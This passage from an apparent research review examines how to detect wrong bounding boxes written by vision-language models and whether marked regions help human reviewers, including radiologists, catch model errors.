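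Averaging the model's uncertainty over all the digits is part of the problem, because it mixes a useful signal with noise. Suppose the left edge of a cup is at 412 on a scale of 0 to 1,000. Changing the 4 to a 7 moves the edge by 30% of the picture's width, probably to another object, while changing the 2 to a 5 makes no visible difference. On a different set of expressions, uncertainty about the hundreds digit had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.75 for three of the models, compared with 0.50 to 0.54 for the units digit. When Cui and colleagues gave more weight to digits that would move the box further, the AUROC range rose from 0.68–0.72 to 0.69–0.78.

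Another reason is that coordinate tokens become "near-deterministic once the model commits" (Shalam, Baruch and colleagues, 2026, *Propose and Attend*). Once a model starts writing the blue cup's position, the remaining digits follow almost automatically, and their probabilities can be as high as if it had chosen the red cup. An unclear picture, such as one where the cup's edge is blurred, can also lower the probabilities even when the model has found the right cup.

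### Attention inside the box

Multi-Token Localized Attention (MTLA), which Shalam and colleagues at Amazon published in July 2026, checks whether the model drew on the region it marked. For each token of the prediction, it adds up the attention weights on the visual tokens inside the box, then averages these sums. A low average makes the prediction suspect. Earlier methods added up attention over the whole image and used only one token of the response. MTLA needs no training, but it requires access to the model's attention weights.

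MTLA was designed to catch objects that a model invents when it lists everything in a picture. Ranking an open model's boxes by MTLA raised its average precision on MSCOCO from 20.4 to 37.0. The score rose even though the boxes stayed the same, because average precision also rewards ranking correct boxes ahead of wrong ones.

Cui and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen3-VL-8B. They asked it to list every object of 80 kinds in 200 images, and 61.5% of its 2,337 boxes were hallucinated. MTLA had an AUROC of 0.886, almost the same as the 0.890 in the original paper. But some of that score came from the order of the list, because later boxes were more often wrong. A box's position in the list alone gave an AUROC of 0.834, and MTLA's AUROC dropped to 0.771 among boxes at similar positions.

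On referring expressions, MTLA scored only 0.55 to 0.61. The difference makes sense because a wrong box in this task usually surrounds something real. If a model invents a teapot at the party table, the box may contain only tablecloth and get little attention, but if it boxes the blue cup instead of the red one, the box still contains a cup and can get high attention.

### A second box from the hidden state

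In November 2026, Cui and colleagues published a method for boxes on the wrong object. They count a box as a wrong-object error if its IoU with the annotated box is below 0.1. Such boxes made up 28% to 48% of errors, depending on the model, and 73% of them covered another object that annotators had marked.

The method obtains a second box from the model's hidden state, the vector of numbers it has computed at a given position in the text:

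1. The model writes boxes for about 2,000 referring expressions. Software saves the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, before the first coordinate.
2. Software fits a linear map that predicts the model's box from this vector. It uses the model's own boxes as targets, so nobody has to annotate anything.
3. For a new expression, the map reads a box *r* from the hidden state, and the model goes on to write its box *b*.

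The self-prediction residual is the disagreement between the two:

*u* = 1 − IoU(*r*, *b*)

Suppose the map puts the cup at (150, 380) to (270, 500), and the model outputs (140, 400) to (240, 500). The boxes share 90 × 100 = 9,000 square pixels and together cover 14,400 + 10,000 − 9,000 = 15,400, so the IoU is 0.58 and the residual is 0.42. If the model instead boxes the other cup, at (600, 400) to (700, 500), the boxes don't overlap and the residual is 1.

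The map is a poor way to locate objects. For three of the models, its boxes were right 39% to 47% of the time, while the written boxes were right 85% to 88% of the time. It can still help detect a wrong-object error, because that only requires distinguishing one cup from the other. When a model boxed the wrong object, the map's box was typically about a quarter of the way from the written box to the right object. That shift is large enough to flag the written box as suspect, but too small to correct it.

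### More wrong objects, but hardly more errors

The residual is weak at catching boxes that surround the right object but fit badly, so Cui and colleagues combined it with a broader score. That score comes from a probe, another linear map on the hidden states, which predicts how far the box would move if the model answered again. They trained the probe by shifting the image slightly and by sampling a second answer. They put both scores on a common scale and gave the residual half the weight of the probe, a ratio they chose using annotated boxes for two models and kept for the other models.

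The combined score reached an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81 for all errors. A probe trained on 2,000 expressions with annotated boxes did about as well, so an auditor without annotations loses little. The table shows the results, averaged over the six models, when a reviewer checks the most suspicious fifth of the boxes.

| How the boxes are ranked | Wrong-object errors caught | All errors caught |
|---|---|---|
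| At random | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| Average log-probability of the coordinates | 30.9% | Not reported |
| Probe | 50.5% | 51.8% |
| Probe and residual | 60.7% | 52.4% |

Adding the residual made the review catch 42 more wrong-object errors across the six models but 41 fewer errors of other kinds, so the total barely changed. This change in which errors are caught is worthwhile for a robot that has to pick up the red cup, because a loose box may do no harm but a box on the blue cup makes it pick up the wrong one. It would be a bad change for somebody measuring the size of a crack in a wall.

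The method adds at most about 13% to the time it takes to write a box. It works less well on small objects because the map's error on everyday photographs is about 7% to 8% of the image's side, and the map can't separate things that are closer together than that. On Objects365, where the error was larger, around 60% to 67% of the written boxes were narrower than twice the error. For targets that small, adding the residual made the ranking of errors worse. Cui and colleagues did not test documents, but 7% of the height of an A4 page is about 2 cm, or several lines of text. The residual is therefore unlikely to reveal that a model has boxed the wrong row of a financial table.

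Much of the signal seems to reflect how hard an expression is for any model. The average residual from the other five models improved wrong-object detection about as much as the model's own residual did. When one model got an expression right and another boxed the wrong object, the residual identified the model at fault in 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. It therefore contains a little information about the particular box.

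Also, some of the boxes counted as errors may be correct. For expressions in other test sets whose annotations were later rechecked, about a third of the wrong-object errors involved an annotation that turned out to be faulty.

### Asking again

An auditor without access to the model's internals can ask it the same question again and compare the boxes. Cui and colleagues tested this by sampling extra answers from two models. One extra answer gave an AUROC of 0.73 to 0.74. Five gave 0.82 to 0.83, close to the combined score, but this required generating six answers instead of one.

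Asking more times can't fix the main weakness, which is that models repeat their mistakes. In another test, the researchers asked seven more times with changes such as a shifted image, added noise or random sampling. Depending on the model, between 21% and 48% of the wrong boxes stayed in roughly the same place all seven times. If a model consistently interprets "the cup left of the lamp" from the wrong side, it will box the blue cup every time.

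*From Seeing to Reporting* (Shi, Gan and Jiang, October 2026) compared asking the same model again with asking a different one. The researchers gave GPT-6.1 and two other commercial models 260 tasks on screenshots. In each task, the model was given an instruction and had to return the point to click, rather than a box, and the point itself was the answer. Software raised an alarm if a second point was farther from the first than 1.5% of the image's longer side, or about 29 pixels on a screen 1,920 pixels wide.

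GPT-6.1 missed the target 23 times. A second call to GPT-6.1 flagged 4 of these errors, and a call to Gemini 3.8 flagged 14. The table also shows Gemini 3.8 checking Sonnet 5.5 and the reverse.

| Model checked | Clicks that missed | Errors caught by the same model | Tasks flagged by the same model | Errors caught by a different model | Tasks flagged by a different model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
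| GPT-6.1 | 8.9% | 17% | 4.2% | 61% | 14.2% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 17.3% | 36% | 8.9% | 71% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 | 27.3% | 27% | 9.6% | 52% | 21.5% |

The different model caught more errors partly because it flagged more tasks. For GPT-6.1, the percentages correspond to about 11 tasks flagged by the same model and 37 by the different one, and in both cases a little over a third of the flagged tasks were actual errors. When Shi and colleagues adjusted the distance so that both checks flagged 6.9% of the tasks, the different model caught 9 of the 23 errors and the same model caught 6. That advantage is much smaller than 14 to 4, and it is uncertain because there were only 23 errors. But making the check with a second GPT-6.1 call more sensitive isn't a simple way to catch 14 errors, because the second call landed near the same wrong point in 83% of them.

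A less accurate model can catch a more accurate model's errors. Gemini 3.8 missed three times as many targets as GPT-6.1 but caught most of GPT-6.1's errors, because the two models usually made different errors.

The same approach works for boxes. In Cui and colleagues' study, disagreement with a second model's box had an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.87 for five models, versus 0.69 to 0.79 for disagreement with the same model's answer to a shifted image. Adding the second model's box to their combined score gave an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.91. To save money, an auditor could run the second model only when the combined score is high. With the study's cut-off, this took about 1.4 runs per box instead of two.

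An alarm doesn't show which of the two models is wrong. Shi and colleagues prove that the outputs alone aren't always enough to tell, because two different scenes can lead to the same pair of outputs. Models can also agree on a wrong answer. In a later test with 600 tasks, GPT-6.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 pointed to the same place in 499, but the click chosen from their points missed the target in 29 of these.

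### Running a separate detector

A dedicated object detector seems to provide a more independent check than a second language model. *Faithful-First Reasoning, Planning, and Acting for Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025, a different group from the one behind *GroundingME*) uses a detector to check every object named in a model's reasoning.

A helper model first extracts the names of the objects. For each name, a small classifier built on CLIP, a model that matches images with text, estimates the probability *p* that the object is in the picture. Grounding DINO then looks for the object and returns boxes, each with a confidence, of which software keeps the highest, *d*. The combined confidence is:

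*c* = 0.7*p* + 0.3*d*

An object counts as present and scores 1 if *c* is above 0.6, and it counts as absent and scores 0 if *c* is below 0.4. In between, it scores *c*. For example, if *p* is 0.9 and *d* is 0.4 for a cup, *c* is 0.63 + 0.12 = 0.75, so the cup counts as present. A reasoning step gets the average score of its objects, and the model has to revise steps that score too low.

This check can catch an invented teapot but not a box around the wrong cup, because it tests whether a cup exists and never compares the detector's box with the model's. Li and colleagues report that their method makes reasoning more faithful to the image, but they measured faithfulness with the same score the method uses to decide what to revise.

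Comparing a model's box directly with a detector's may not help much. Cui and colleagues ran a small version of Grounding DINO on the same expressions as three Qwen models and measured how far its best box disagreed with the model's. Adding this disagreement to their probe raised the AUROC for wrong-object errors by just 0.001. One possible reason is that detectors are better at finding cups than at working out which cup is left of the lamp. Another is that Qwen used Grounding DINO to help make training boxes for Qwen2.5-VL, so the two may share some mistakes.

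### Reading a crop

Software can also cut out part of the image, enlarge it and ask the model again. *SAVOR* (Ding, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains models to give a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer, and takes this second look only when the confidence is below 0.5. Software then finds the smallest region that contains 10% of the answer's attention, enlarges it and asks again. The second answer replaces the first if its confidence is at least 0.5. Otherwise the model responds that it is not sure.

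SAVOR depends on the model's stated confidence being realistic, so its training rewards confidence that matches the share of correct answers. On POPE's adversarial questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.085 with this reward and 0.272 after similar training without it. SAVOR checks answers, not boxes, and uses the model's attention to choose which part of the image to crop. It doesn't recheck wrong answers that the model gives confidently.

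To check lists of boxes, Shi and colleagues first asked a model for the boxes of all the elements on a screen, or all the products on a shop shelf. They then cut the image into four overlapping parts and asked again for each part. Software deleted any box from the full image that lay wholly within a part if the model didn't report it again there.

Deleting a false box removes an error, but deleting a correct one adds an error because the object is then missing from the list. The check therefore helps only if fewer than half of the deleted boxes were correct. It reduced errors by 20% to 46% in four of the six combinations of model and image type. In the other two, 62% and 76% of the unconfirmed boxes were correct, and errors increased. An auditor who plans to delete boxes automatically should first check a few by hand. Using five labelled images, Shi and colleagues correctly predicted whether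 deletion would help on the remaining images in 83% of trials, although those trials confirmed the boxes with a second call on the full image.

A simpler variant would crop to the box the model cites and ask the question again. This would catch boxes that contain nothing relevant, but the crop removes the surroundings that identify the object. A tight crop of the blue cup doesn't show that the cup is on the wrong side of the lamp, and a crop of one cell in a financial table loses the column heading.

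### Boxing the mistake in a caption

So far, the software has checked the box itself. In *GAVEL* (Gao, Hashimoto and Saito, 2026), a model instead uses boxes to show errors in a sentence. It receives an image and the sentence, explains what is wrong with the sentence and boxes the part of the image that shows the error. If models could do this well, an auditor could run one over another model's captions and go straight to the suspect regions.

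The test has 5,606 sentences with 2,569 images. The mismatches are real errors made by models that describe or generate images. Annotators explained each mistake and drew the boxes. GPT-5 scored the explanations from 0 to 100, although it was also one of the models tested.

| Model | Explanation score | Boxes with IoU of at least 0.3 | At least 0.5 | At least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 70 | 34.1% | 17.4% | 6.5% |
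| Qwen3-VL-30B | 62 | 30.8% | 22.8% | 16.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54 | 15.1% | 12.1% | 9.1% |
| InternVL3.5-30B | 52 | 23.5% | 15.8% | 9.4% |

GPT-5 was much better at explaining mistakes than at drawing boxes around them. Even at the lenient threshold of 0.3, about two thirds of its boxes failed. As with GPT-5.4 on CiteVQA, it may often have found the right thing but written inaccurate coordinates for it, so later GPT models would probably score higher.

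The correct region is also harder to define than in an ordinary location test. If a caption says "three cups" and there are two, an annotator might box each cup separately, draw one box around both, or box the whole table. Gao and colleagues found that annotators often drew several boxes for counting mistakes.

A caption checker must also avoid flagging correct sentences. GPT-5's explanations scored 58 on sentences without a mistake, its lowest score in any category, which suggests that it often reported mistakes that weren't there. InternVL3.5-8B scored 82 on these sentences but only 44 overall, so it may have scored higher on them because it reported mistakes less often.

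Training on about 35,000 annotated pairs raised one model's accuracy at boxing mistakes from 12.1% to 30.2% (at an IoU of 0.5), but it raised the model's explanation score only from 54 to 58. A model can therefore learn to box mistakes better without explaining them much better, so an auditor shouldn't take a well-placed box as a sign that the explanation is right.

### What a review budget buys

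Suppose a model writes 1,000 boxes, of which 140 are wrong, and an auditor has time to review 200. Five of the six models tested by Cui and colleagues had error rates between 11% and 15%, so 140 is realistic for them. Suppose also that 50 of the errors are on the wrong object and that the auditor recognizes every wrong box. The average shares caught in their study then give these approximate numbers:

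| How the 200 boxes are chosen | Wrong-object errors found (of 50) | Other errors found (of 90) | All errors found (of 140) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 10 | 18 | 28 |
| Probe | 25 | 48 | 73 |
| Probe and residual | 30 | 43 | 73 |

With either ranking, the auditor finds 73 errors instead of 28 for the same work, though 127 of the 200 reviewed boxes are correct. Another 67 errors remain among the 800 unreviewed boxes, an error rate of about 8%, down from 14%. The estimate of 73 may be slightly low because the averages include LLaVA-1.5, which got 38% of its boxes wrong. Even a perfect ranking would put only about half of that model's errors in the top fifth.

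Finding nearly all the errors takes much more work. In a related test, a cut-off low enough to catch 95% of the errors also flagged 49% to 59% of the correct boxes. At those rates, the auditor in this example would have to review about 555 to 640 boxes to find 133 of the 140 errors.

An auditor may prefer to fix an acceptable error rate and let software decide how many boxes to review. Setting the cut-off for this requires some annotated boxes from the same kind of image as those being audited. When Cui and colleagues set a cut-off on RefCOCO for an error rate of at most 8% and applied it to Objects365, the two Qwen2.5-VL models exceeded that rate in 68% and 78% of trials.

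Selecting 200 boxes this way is much less useful for finding wrong answers. In Wu and colleagues' test, about 38% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers with a wrong box were wrong, compared with 24% of those with a right box. At those rates, about 58 of the answers accompanying the 73 wrong boxes and 127 right ones would be wrong, compared with about 52 for 200 boxes chosen at random. The true gain could be larger, because a picture that makes a model misplace its box may also make it more likely to answer wrongly. Cui and colleagues couldn't measure this because their models wrote only boxes.

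## Can people catch wrong answers by looking at the boxes?

Software can rank answers for review, but a person still has to judge the flagged ones. Some kinds of error are harder for reviewers to find, because a box draws their attention to one place and the mistake may be somewhere else.

### What a reviewer would see

A box around the wrong object, such as the cup on the wrong side of the lamp, is the easiest error to catch. The error is harder to catch when the boxed object resembles the target. *Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner* (2025), which includes tests of whether models can judge marks on images, gives an example where the request is to box a white, circular pill, but the box surrounds a translucent capsule filled with white particles. A hurried reviewer might well miss the error.

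If the model invents a teapot and the box contains only tablecloth, the error is obvious in a clear photograph. On a specialist image, the reviewer needs to know what should be there. *Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection* shows X-rays on which the software marked one patient's rib and another's pacemaker as abnormalities. A radiologist can recognize both marks as errors, but a patient probably couldn't.

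When the model boxes the right region but misreads it, the reviewer has to read the region to catch the error. If the model boxes the right cell in a financial table but writes 1,870 instead of 1,370, the box lets the reviewer check the number quickly. The check works only if the reviewer reads the region more reliably than the model does, which is likely for a printed number and less likely for a faint shadow on a scan.

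Sometimes a model reads every region correctly but combines the information wrongly. It might box the revenue for 2023 and 2024, then divide by the wrong one to get the growth rate. Both boxes are correct, so the reviewer has to redo the calculation to find the error. *Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* describes a similar problem in cancer staging, which combines findings about the tumour, the lymph nodes and any distant spread into one classification. One type of explanation let radiologists verify individual lesions and find local errors, but not judge the logic of the overall classification.

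Errors are hardest to catch when the model leaves out relevant evidence, because no box marks what is missing. Suppose a contract sets a fee in one clause and waives it in a footnote two pages later. If the model reports the fee and boxes only the clause, the box matches the answer and nothing in it points to the waiver. On the X-ray with the marked rib, the software had also missed a cancer lower in the same lung. A reviewer who looked only at the mark would correctly dismiss it as a false alarm, and might then call the X-ray clear.

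### Answers with nothing to box

Boxes don't help people much in checking an answer that something is absent. The evidence for "there is no fracture" is the whole length of every bone in the image, so the model can either omit the box or box the entire image, which doesn't narrow the reviewer's search. It could box each bone to indicate that it was checked, but a box around an intact rib looks the same whether or not the model examined the rib. Similarly, to check the answer that a 40-page contract has no termination clause, the reviewer still has to search all 40 pages.

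Boxes also do little to help people check judgements about a whole scene. A box around the table is little evidence that a party looks formal, because that judgement depends on the clothes, the room and the lighting together.

A model can make a count checkable by putting a point on each object it counted. If it answers "There are seven cups" and draws one box around the table, the reviewer has to count from scratch. With a point on each cup, the reviewer can look for points without a cup, cups with two points and cups with none, then check that the number of points matches the answer. Points also suit crowded pictures, where boxes would overlap. The reviewer still has to look for missed cups in the unmarked parts of the table, but the points make them much easier to spot than a number alone does.

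### How explanations persuade

People who check answers don't always look this carefully. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) studied this problem using written explanations. They gave 80 crowdworkers 20 claims each, half of them false, and split the workers into groups. One group read explanations by ChatGPT, one read ten passages from Wikipedia, and one read only the claims.

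| Help given | All claims judged correctly | When ChatGPT was right | When ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% |

ChatGPT's explanations were as useful overall as the passages, and people spent 1.01 minutes per claim with them instead of 2.53. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people with no help. They also spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones, so the errors don't seem to have made them suspicious.

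The model in that study is long out of date, but wrong explanations still persuade people. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measured false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong. False trust was lowest when people saw arguments both for and against the answer, but it was still 40.9%.

Highlighted text is more like a bounding box than a written explanation is, because it marks a place in the source. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) had models repeat the question with its key facts marked and then mark the same facts in their reasoning. In the study, 63 students each judged ten answers, with or without the coloured highlights, and had up to two minutes per answer. Highlights cut the average time from 62 to 47 seconds. Students accepted 84% of the right answers with highlights and 79% without, but they caught only 55% of the wrong answers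 with highlights, compared with 72% without.

At these rates, highlights improve the reviewer's overall accuracy only if more than about 75% of the model's answers are right. If 10 of 100 answers are wrong, a reviewer without highlights accepts about 2.8 of the wrong answers and rejects about 19 right ones. With highlights, the reviewer accepts about 4.5 wrong answers and rejects 14 right ones. Highlights therefore reduce the total number of mistakes but let more wrong answers through, which is a poor result for anyone whose job is to catch them.

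### Doctors and marked scans

The best evidence on marked regions comes from radiology, because software has marked suspicious areas on medical images for decades. These marks usually come from specialised detectors, or from researchers imitating them, not from a language model writing coordinates.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave 222 physicians chest X-rays with a correct diagnosis, sometimes with the relevant area marked. Correct marks raised the accuracy of physicians in internal and emergency medicine by 5.7%. The gain for radiologists was 3.4% and not statistically significant. The analysis excluded one of the eight cases, a normal X-ray, because it had nothing to mark.

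*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023) tested how wrong AI verdicts affect radiologists' decisions. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in several sessions and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. The researchers made up the AI's verdicts, 12 of which were wrong, and in one session added a box to each X-ray with an "abnormal" verdict. The table gives the results for those 12 cases from the five radiologists in the analysis.

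| Wrong verdict | Radiologists' error | No AI | AI without boxes | AI with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer called normal (4 cases) | No follow-up | 2.7% | 33.0% | 20.7% |
| No cancer, called abnormal (8 cases) | Unneeded follow-up | 51.4% | 86.0% | 80.5% |

Wrong advice was very harmful with or without boxes. The small drop from 86.0% to 80.5% was not statistically significant, even though a box in a healthy lung should have been easy to reject, since the radiologist could look inside it and find nothing.

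The drop in missed cancers was significant, even though those four X-rays had no box. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that boxes on other images saved the radiologists effort, leaving them more attention for the unmarked ones. The order of the sessions could also explain the drop, because the session with boxes always came last, when the radiologists had already read the same X-rays three times. The result also rests on 20 readings, so it is weak evidence that boxes protect against omissions.

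An older experiment by Alberdi and colleagues, which Bernstein and colleagues describe, suggests the opposite. When detection software missed a cancer on a mammogram, readers identified the cancer in 21% of readings made with the software and 46% of readings made without it.

### Some reviewers follow the boxes

Averages can hide large differences between people. In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays twice, first with boxes and then, at least two weeks later, without them. They were told that the boxes came from an AI that was right about 80% of the time. In fact, the correct boxes came from a dataset's annotations, and a radiologist placed the false ones on things that people often mistake for lesions, such as overlapping ribs.

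The next table shows how many X-rays each radiologist judged correctly, worked out from the published percentages.

| X-rays | Radiologist 1, boxes | No boxes | Radiologist 2, boxes | No boxes | Radiologist 3, boxes | No boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion with a correct box (96) | 80 | 67 | 95 | 79 | 82 | 61 |
| Lesion without a box on it (24) | 17 | 14 | 2 | 16 | 13 | 11 |
| No lesion, false box (12) | 11 | 12 | 2 | 7 | 10 | 12 |

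All three radiologists found more of the correctly boxed lesions. Radiologists 1 and 3 also rejected nearly all the false boxes and found slightly more of the unmarked lesions. Radiologist 2 mostly agreed with what the boxes implied, and found only 2 of the 24 unmarked lesions in the session with boxes but 16 in the later session without them. This radiologist was also the fastest, taking a median of 5.2 seconds on the correctly boxed X-rays, compared with 14.6 and 13.2 for the others.

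The study had three participants and a fixed order of sessions, so it can't show how common each pattern is. It does show why a single average for "people with boxes" could mislead. On the correctly boxed X-rays, the boxes led the radiologists to look at the lesion 1.3 seconds sooner but added 4.9 seconds to the reading time. The radiologists also looked at more of the lungs. A box therefore doesn't have to narrow the search, though one of the three seems to have relied on the box instead of searching.

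Experience helps people catch wrong marks. In Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in the blood vessels of the brain, on 20 scans. They used commercial software that outlines suspected aneurysms, and half the scans had at least one false mark. Without the software, the three least experienced readers rated the falsely marked spots as certainly harmless 63% of the time. With the marks, they did so 23% of the time, and they recommended 21 follow-up MRI scans for these spots instead of 9. The three most experienced readers rated the spots as certainly harmless 63% of the time both with and without the marks.

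The software also helped the beginners find all of the real aneurysms, up from 69% without it, and cut the whole group's average reading time from 179 to 136 seconds. The time saved here and the time added on chest X-rays may both be typical, since a mark saves a long search through a stack of brain images but adds one more thing to check on a single X-ray.

Wrong advice can mislead experts even when no box is shown. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after receiving a suggested category. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. Some of the harm in studies with marked regions must therefore come from the suggested answer rather than the marking.

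False marks can also be more common in practice than in these experiments. In the evaluation of lung nodule software, the software found about 58 cancers and raised 943 false alarms, so roughly 94% of the X-rays it flagged showed no cancer. A radiologist who dismisses many false marks may become harder to persuade, or may start to dismiss correct ones.

### Photographs, documents and web pages

For ordinary photographs, the closest evidence comes from attention maps. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions* (2021) asked people to predict whether a model would answer a question about an image correctly. People who saw the model's attention map did no better than people who saw only the image and the question. They tended to expect a right answer when the map highlighted the relevant area, so the map misled them when the model's answer was wrong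 anyway. A box around the relevant area likewise encourages people to expect a right answer.

*A Study on Multimodal and Interactive Explanations for Visual Question Answering* (2020) found that people's predictions improved more when they rated an explanation as helpful, but only when the system was right. Reviewers' ratings of the boxes are therefore a poor measure of whether the boxes help them catch errors.

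A document model can be built so that a wrong box is a stronger sign of a wrong answer. *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (Indrehus, Duric and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that first predicts a box for the answer. Software then crops the page to that box, and the model writes its answer from the crop alone. On average, the boxes covered 70% of the true answer area when the answer was right and 13% when it was wrong.

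In a study with 17 people, participants reliably told right answers from wrong ones and could work out the correct answer from the marked regions alone. The design lowers accuracy, however. On the larger of two datasets, the model scored 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives credit for nearly matching text, while an ordinary model that used the whole page at higher resolution scored 0.92. The restriction also suits questions whose answer is written in one place, but would be useless for the waived fee in the contract.

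*PageGuide* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger study on web pages. Its browser extension highlights the text behind an answer, and draws boxes and arrows on maps, charts and images. Each of 92 people checked eight answers, some right and some wrong, with and without the marked evidence. Marking the evidence raised their accuracy from 65% to 77% and cut the average time from 73 to 67 seconds.

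This is the most encouraging result for boxes. The highlights in *HoT*, by contrast, would have lowered accuracy from about 76% to 70% on an even mix of right and wrong answers. One possible reason is that *PageGuide* marks the original page, where a reader can see the surrounding content, while *HoT* marks the model's rewritten copy of the question.

Reviewers may still not look beyond the marks. In *HANSEL* (2026), people used saved pages with highlighted evidence to check the work of web agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on websites. In 23 of the 46 trials they completed correctly, they never opened the live site. This is efficient if the saved pages contain everything relevant, but reviewers would miss any evidence the agent didn't save. In *VArify* (2026), a study of answers about food science, participants started from the answer and looked for entries that matched it.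 Some accepted an answer after checking only a few entries. A reviewer who checks a contract fee this way will stop reading at the clause that sets it.

Showing people how good the evidence is can help them catch wrong answers. In *Believing without Seeing* (2025), explanations from models that answer questions about images misled people when the model's answer was wrong. Adding scores for the quality of each explanation made people more accurate and less likely to rely on the model too much.

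### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have tested whether the boxes that a current general-purpose model writes for its own answers help people catch its errors. *PageGuide* is the closest, but it locates the text to highlight by looking up numbered page elements, and it compares marked evidence only with no marked evidence. In the medical experiments, people or specialised software chose the regions.

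The experiment would show reviewers the same questions and answers in three conditions: with no box, with the model's box, and with a random box of the same size. The researchers would record how many wrong answers reviewers accept, how many right ones they reject, and how long they take. If reviewers accept more wrong answers with the model's box than with no box, the box makes wrong answers more convincing. If a random box has the same effect, reviewers are responding mostly to the presence of a box rather than its contents.

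A random box will often land on bare wall, which might make people reject right answers too. A fourth condition could therefore put the box on a plausible nearby object, such as the other cup. The analysis would also need to separate results by type of error, since a box may help people notice that the model picked the wrong object but make them more likely to believe it when it misreads the right one.

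Such a study would need about 120 independent judgements of wrong answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop as large as the one in *HoT*, where the share of wrong answers that people caught fell from 72% to 55%. In practice it would need more, because judgements by the same person are not independent.
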